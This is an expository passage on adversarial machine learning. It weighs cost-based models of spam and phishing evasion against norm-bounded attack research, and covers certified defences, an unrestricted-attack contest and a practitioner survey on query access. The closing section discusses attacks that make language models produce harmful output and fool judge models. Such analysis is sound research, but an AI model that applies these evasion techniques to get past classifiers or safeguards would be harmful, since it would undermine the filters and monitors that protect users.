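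A spammer may lose some accounts while trying to get past a classifier. Norm-bounded research leaves this out because its attacker has no account to lose or replace. The risk of losing an account deters people who have an audience to keep, but spammers can cheaply buy another. If each failed attempt loses a 4-cent account, 100 failures cost $4.

Studying a single model makes attackers look stronger than they are. The researcher records a success as soon as the model errs, but a spammer may still have to get past checks on the address, the account and the link. In Biggio and colleagues' tests, SpamAssassin caught at least three-quarters of the emails even when the text in the pictures was most distorted.

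The standard problem also leaves out what an attack costs the attacker. At Spamdot's rates for hiring a botnet, Storm's pharmacy campaign would have lost money on the messages that Kanich and colleagues tracked, even though some got past the filters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that even an imperfect malware detector can be useful if it relies on features that are expensive for attackers to change.

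Finally, a norm-bounded attacker can't give up or switch to another scheme. Penny-stock promoters largely stopped sending spam when it no longer moved share prices, and in Britain, losses grew from the kinds of fraud that checking the recipient's name doesn't prevent. A defence can therefore succeed without making any classifier more robust. The software company that reported counterfeiters to their banks, for example, closed down shops that filters had failed to stop.

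### Models that put a price on evasion

Some researchers had included costs years before image classifiers became the main subject. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game in which every alteration to a message has a cost and getting through has a value. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that will fool the filter, and makes them only if

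cost of the cheapest disguise < value of getting through

In the earlier naive Bayes example, the watch seller's first email had spam odds of 800 to 1, and the filter blocked anything above 9 to 1 (a probability of 90%). To illustrate with invented prices, suppose that getting a batch of emails through is worth $5, each padding word loses $1 in sales because it confuses some buyers, and removing "replica" loses $4.

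| Change | Odds of spam | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | $0 | Blocked |
| Add "meeting" | 80 | $1 | Blocked |
| Add "meeting" and "agenda" | 8 | $2 | Delivered |
| Remove "replica" | 20 | $4 | Blocked |
| Remove "replica", add "attached" | 4 | $5 | Delivered |

The seller adds two words and gains $3. If each padding word cost $3, the cheapest disguise would cost $6, and the seller would not bother. A filter that is easy to fool can therefore still stop this attack, as long as fooling it costs the seller more than it earns.

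The model can also treat a lost legitimate email as worse for the filter's owner than a missed spam message. The owner works out the spammer's best response and adjusts the filter to counter it. In experiments on spam, Dalvi and colleagues found that a filter built this way could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

Their calculation requires each side to know the other's costs, which they admit is unlikely, and it mainly covers one move by each side. In the calculation, a spammer who finds every disguise too expensive sends the message unchanged, but a real spammer could write a completely different message, hire another botnet or sell something else.

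Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drop the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker can submit messages, see whether the filter calls them spam, and use the answers to search for the cheapest one that passes. They measure cost from an ideal message, the best sales pitch the spammer could send if there were no filter:

cost = a₁ × |change in feature 1| + a₂ × |change in feature 2| + …

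Each a measures how much changing one feature of the message hurts the spammer. Removing the product's name, for example, would hurt more than removing most other words.

Lowd and Meek proved that this search can be quite easy against filters that add up weighted evidence, as naive Bayes does. If the features are numbers that can vary freely, the attacker needs to change only the one that lowers the score most per dollar. Words are harder because each is either present or absent, and even finding out whether a particular word ever affects the verdict can take an impractical amount of computation. But if every change costs the same, a spammer who doesn't fully understand the filter can still find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of test messages required stays manageable as the vocabulary grows.

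When every word is equally costly to change, Lowd and Meek's cost function counts the words changed, which is an ℓ0 norm. A norm-bounded attack allows all changes within its budget equally and none beyond it. Under Lowd and Meek's function, each further change adds a little to the cost, and a more valuable payload justifies a larger change.

They assume that the messages most like the ideal pitch sell best. The watch seller's email about a present for Dad shares no words with the original pitch, so by that assumption it should sell very badly, yet it might sell just as many watches. Their model also leaves out the effort of searching for a disguise, and its filter neither learns from the test messages nor bans the sender.

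*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) ranks attacks on phishing detectors by the access they require. In the easiest attack, the attacker can edit only the phishing page, knows some of the features the detector uses, and never sees a verdict. In harder attacks, the attacker can tamper with the detector's own software, either where it turns the page into numbers or just before those numbers reach the model.

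In a test of 12 attacks on 18 detectors, the low-effort attacks had very uneven results. On one dataset, the simplest detector that used both the web address and the page's code caught 86% of unaltered pages but only 36% after the strongest low-effort attack. Two better detectors fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On another dataset, one detector showed no statistically clear loss. Some changes backfired. A detector that looked only at web addresses caught 56% of the original pages and about 84% of the altered ones, because the attacker had guessed wrongly about what would look innocent.

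Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan argue that even a small loss matters, since phishers put up thousands of pages a day and the easy changes take only seconds. But they rank attacks by access, give no prices, and leave measuring human effort to later research. Their attacker also starts with a page that no blocklist includes. They acknowledge that phishers move from site to site to stay off these lists, but their experiments don't include the cost or benefit of moving.

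Apruzzese's other study from that year, on whether real attackers compute gradients, called for cost to be used more generally. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) takes up the idea and proposes adding cost to the knowledge, abilities and goal that researchers usually use to describe an attacker. An attack is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds its cost, and a defence only if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. By this rule, a company with a 10% chance of losing $50,000 should spend up to $5,000 on a defence that removes the risk.

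Applying this principle requires numbers, and Kanich and colleagues had to infiltrate a botnet to get them for a single campaign. It also requires comparing the attack with the attacker's other options. A fraudster may never carry out a profitable attack on a bank's classifier if persuading the customer is more profitable.

### The case for studying small changes

Many researchers who work on small changes know that spammers aren't limited to them. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped define the norm-bounded problem in an earlier paper. He and his two co-authors on that paper meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped a solution would carry over to harder ones.

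Norm-bounded robustness has the advantage of being easy to evaluate. Two laboratories can use the same pictures and the same limit on how much each picture may be changed, and see whose classifier makes fewer mistakes. Withstanding anything a spammer might try is a better goal, but nobody can test for it.

A limit on the attacker's changes also makes it possible to prove that a defence works. The simple cat classifier described earlier answers "cat" if a picture scores above zero, and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most four levels can lower that score by at most 40. A picture that scores +50 will therefore still score at least +10, whatever method the attacker uses. Researchers call a defence with this kind of proof a certified defence. Such proofs are harder for neural networks, but no later attack within the limit can overturn them, whereas later attacks did overturn the 18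 defences that Gilmer and colleagues mention.

A similar proof works for the watch seller's email. Suppose no word the seller can add divides the odds of spam by more than 10. The original offer, with odds of 800, is then certain to stay above the threshold of 9 if the seller adds one word, but not if the seller adds two. Nobody can limit the seller to one word, though. The proof about the cat picture also doesn't apply to a sticker that covers 1,000 pixels, which could lower the score by as much as 255 (1,000 pixels × 255 levels × a weight of 0.001).

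Tests on small changes also put an upper limit on a classifier's accuracy against attackers with more options, because those attackers can still make every small change. A classifier that is right only 40% of the time against small changes will be right at most 40% of the time against an equally well-informed attacker who may also use stickers and rotations. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and consider even this limited problem largely unsolved after a decade of work.

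The argument holds only if the freer attacker can make the small change. A card thief can't directly edit the spending totals a bank calculates, so the bank loses nothing if its classifier would fail on an impossible set of totals. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan add that someone who controls the bank's software could create such an input, but that person would need much more access than a thief usually has.

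Small changes are also interesting for reasons other than security. The research began when people were surprised to find that a classifier could recognise a photograph but fail on a copy that looked the same to the human eye. Such failures are evidence of what the classifier has learned. For one artificial dataset, Gilmer and other researchers had proved that a classifier with even a tiny rate of ordinary errors must also fail on inputs close to typical ones. The only way to make it much more resistant to small changes was to reduce its ordinary errors. Nobody had shown that this holds as tightly for photographs, but it suggests that robustness and accuracy may be closely related. Gilmer and colleagues would be happy to see work on small changes presented as a contribution to machine learning in general, with no claim to improve security.

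Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors about what makes a classifier insecure. They thought a classifier with more errors of any kind should be easier to attack. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find one easily, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method fools most undefended classifiers with high probability, which makes it more useful to an attacker than rare accidental errors.

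On this view, the right defence depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose a defence improves accuracy on attacked inputs by G but lowers it on ordinary inputs by C, and attackers send a share q of all inputs. The defence is worthwhile when

q × G > (1 − q) × C

For one defended image classifier, the break-even share was 7.1%, which means that the defence gained about 13 points on attacked pictures for every point it lost on ordinary ones. That share includes only attackers who use the kind of small change the defence is built for. Spammers sent about 65% of all email in May 2007, far more than 7.1%, but most of them have no reason to use such changes.

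### Does the protection carry over to larger changes?

Progress on the toy problem has mostly not carried over as hoped. The best defences train the classifier directly on inputs with small changes, but Gilmer and colleagues report that these defences don't seem to generalise to other kinds of attack. A classifier that withstands small changes to every pixel can still fail when someone rotates the picture slightly.

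Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its designers had trained a classifier to withstand changes to each pixel of up to 30% of the range from black to white, and nobody had broken it within that limit. The researchers changed only the background, but by any amount. People could still read the digits easily, but the classifier got every one wrong.

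In one test, researchers drew a single line across the picture at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the classifier, which made a mistake after a median of six attempts. The test covered only one defence and one very simple dataset, but the method is close to what image spammers did when they drew lines through their text.

A defence can make a real system worse. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased errors on ordinary pictures, which helps anyone who submits unaltered inputs and waits for a mistake. For a spam filter, more errors on ordinary email could also mean losing more legitimate messages.

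Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from an attack that people already use. They praise a study by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling suspicious words and designed a filter to handle the misspellings. The filter could still make mistakes, but it addressed a common problem of the time. For images, Gilmer and colleagues suggest training a classifier on some kinds of change, such as rotations, and testing it on others, such as added lines. This gives a measurable result without limiting the size of the change, and it imitates the defender's usual position of not knowing what attackers will try next.

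### A contest with no size limit

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would build a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "don't know". Attackers would receive its full code and could submit any picture, as long as human judges unanimously agreed that it showed a bird or a bicycle.

A single confident mistake would break the defence. The first classifier to go unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize money. To stop defenders from building a classifier that always answers "don't know", the rules allowed that answer on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

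The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that altered pixels and one that moved or rotated the picture. They expected many entrants to beat these with defences that would fail against any other attack, and hoped this would show why the full contest was needed.

These rules let attackers choose any picture and try repeatedly, but they are stricter on the defender than most businesses need to be. A filter that let through one spam message in 1,000 would do well in Virus Bulletin's test and lose this contest immediately. In practice, "don't know" answers also create work, because a person then has to decide. Carminati and colleagues assumed that a bank's analysts could inspect about 1% of payments, far less than 20%. Attackers in the contest also don't have to sell anything. They win with any picture that fools the classifier, however long it took to make.

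### How much access do outsiders have?

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 AI practitioners to find out how often outsiders have the access that published attacks assume. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both examine their model and submit inputs to it, while 34.6% said that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could examine the model.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

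| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | None |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | None |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | Not applicable |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range of query counts that is rare in practice and should try to develop attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. If those systems are included, about 24% of the total were exposed.

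Cheap accounts could raise the figure further. If a service allows 100 queries per account and accounts cost 4 cents each, an attacker can buy 1,000 queries for 40 cents. The survey didn't cover whether users could get around the limit by buying more accounts, and a researcher who treats the limit as fixed will underestimate how many queries a spammer can make.

Another 7.4% of participants let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results. A spammer is in much the same position when a filter moves a message to the junk folder without telling the sender. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on such attackers, who have to rely on a substitute model.

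Only about one participant in seven worked for a cybersecurity company, so the survey provides little evidence about spam filters or fraud detectors. Participants also reported only the access they knew about, and an attacker may be able to obtain a copy of a model that its owner believes is private.

### What happened when researchers dropped the limit

Research on attacking language models rarely bounds attacks by a norm. Almost any prompt counts as a fair attack if it makes the model produce something harmful. Critics of the small-change problem had asked for this kind of realism, but Rando and colleagues argue that it has made progress harder to measure.

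People can easily tell when a classifier has mislabelled a picture of a cat, but they disagree about which answers from a language model are harmful. Researchers often use a second language model to judge the answers, and an attack may fool that model too. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so another laboratory may be unable to repeat a result.

Rando and colleagues see two good reasons to study attacks, which are to expose a real danger and to understand the science. They think an untidy demonstration can be valuable for exposing a danger if the harm is clear. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems like the norm-bounded one, because researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving broader ones. They also report the opposing view that the field has become harder because it is finally dealing with real attackers.

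Work on spam and phishing suggests that realistic problems can still be well defined. Kanich and colleagues put no limit on what the spammers could write and still counted 28 attempted purchases. The 2021 phishing contest set no limit on changes to a page's code, yet its organisers could count every evasion. In both cases, researchers could measure success because they knew what the payload was, whereas "harmful" answers from a language model have no single payload to check for.

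The harm a single failure can do also differs between settings. Some people have argued that several imperfect layers of defence might be enough if they make failures rare. Email providers deal with spam this way, and it works because one more advertisement for watches does little damage. Rando and colleagues doubt that it will be enough for more capable language models, where even a rare successful attack could do serious harm. They also worry that complicated, secret defences make the remaining weaknesses harder for outside researchers to find.
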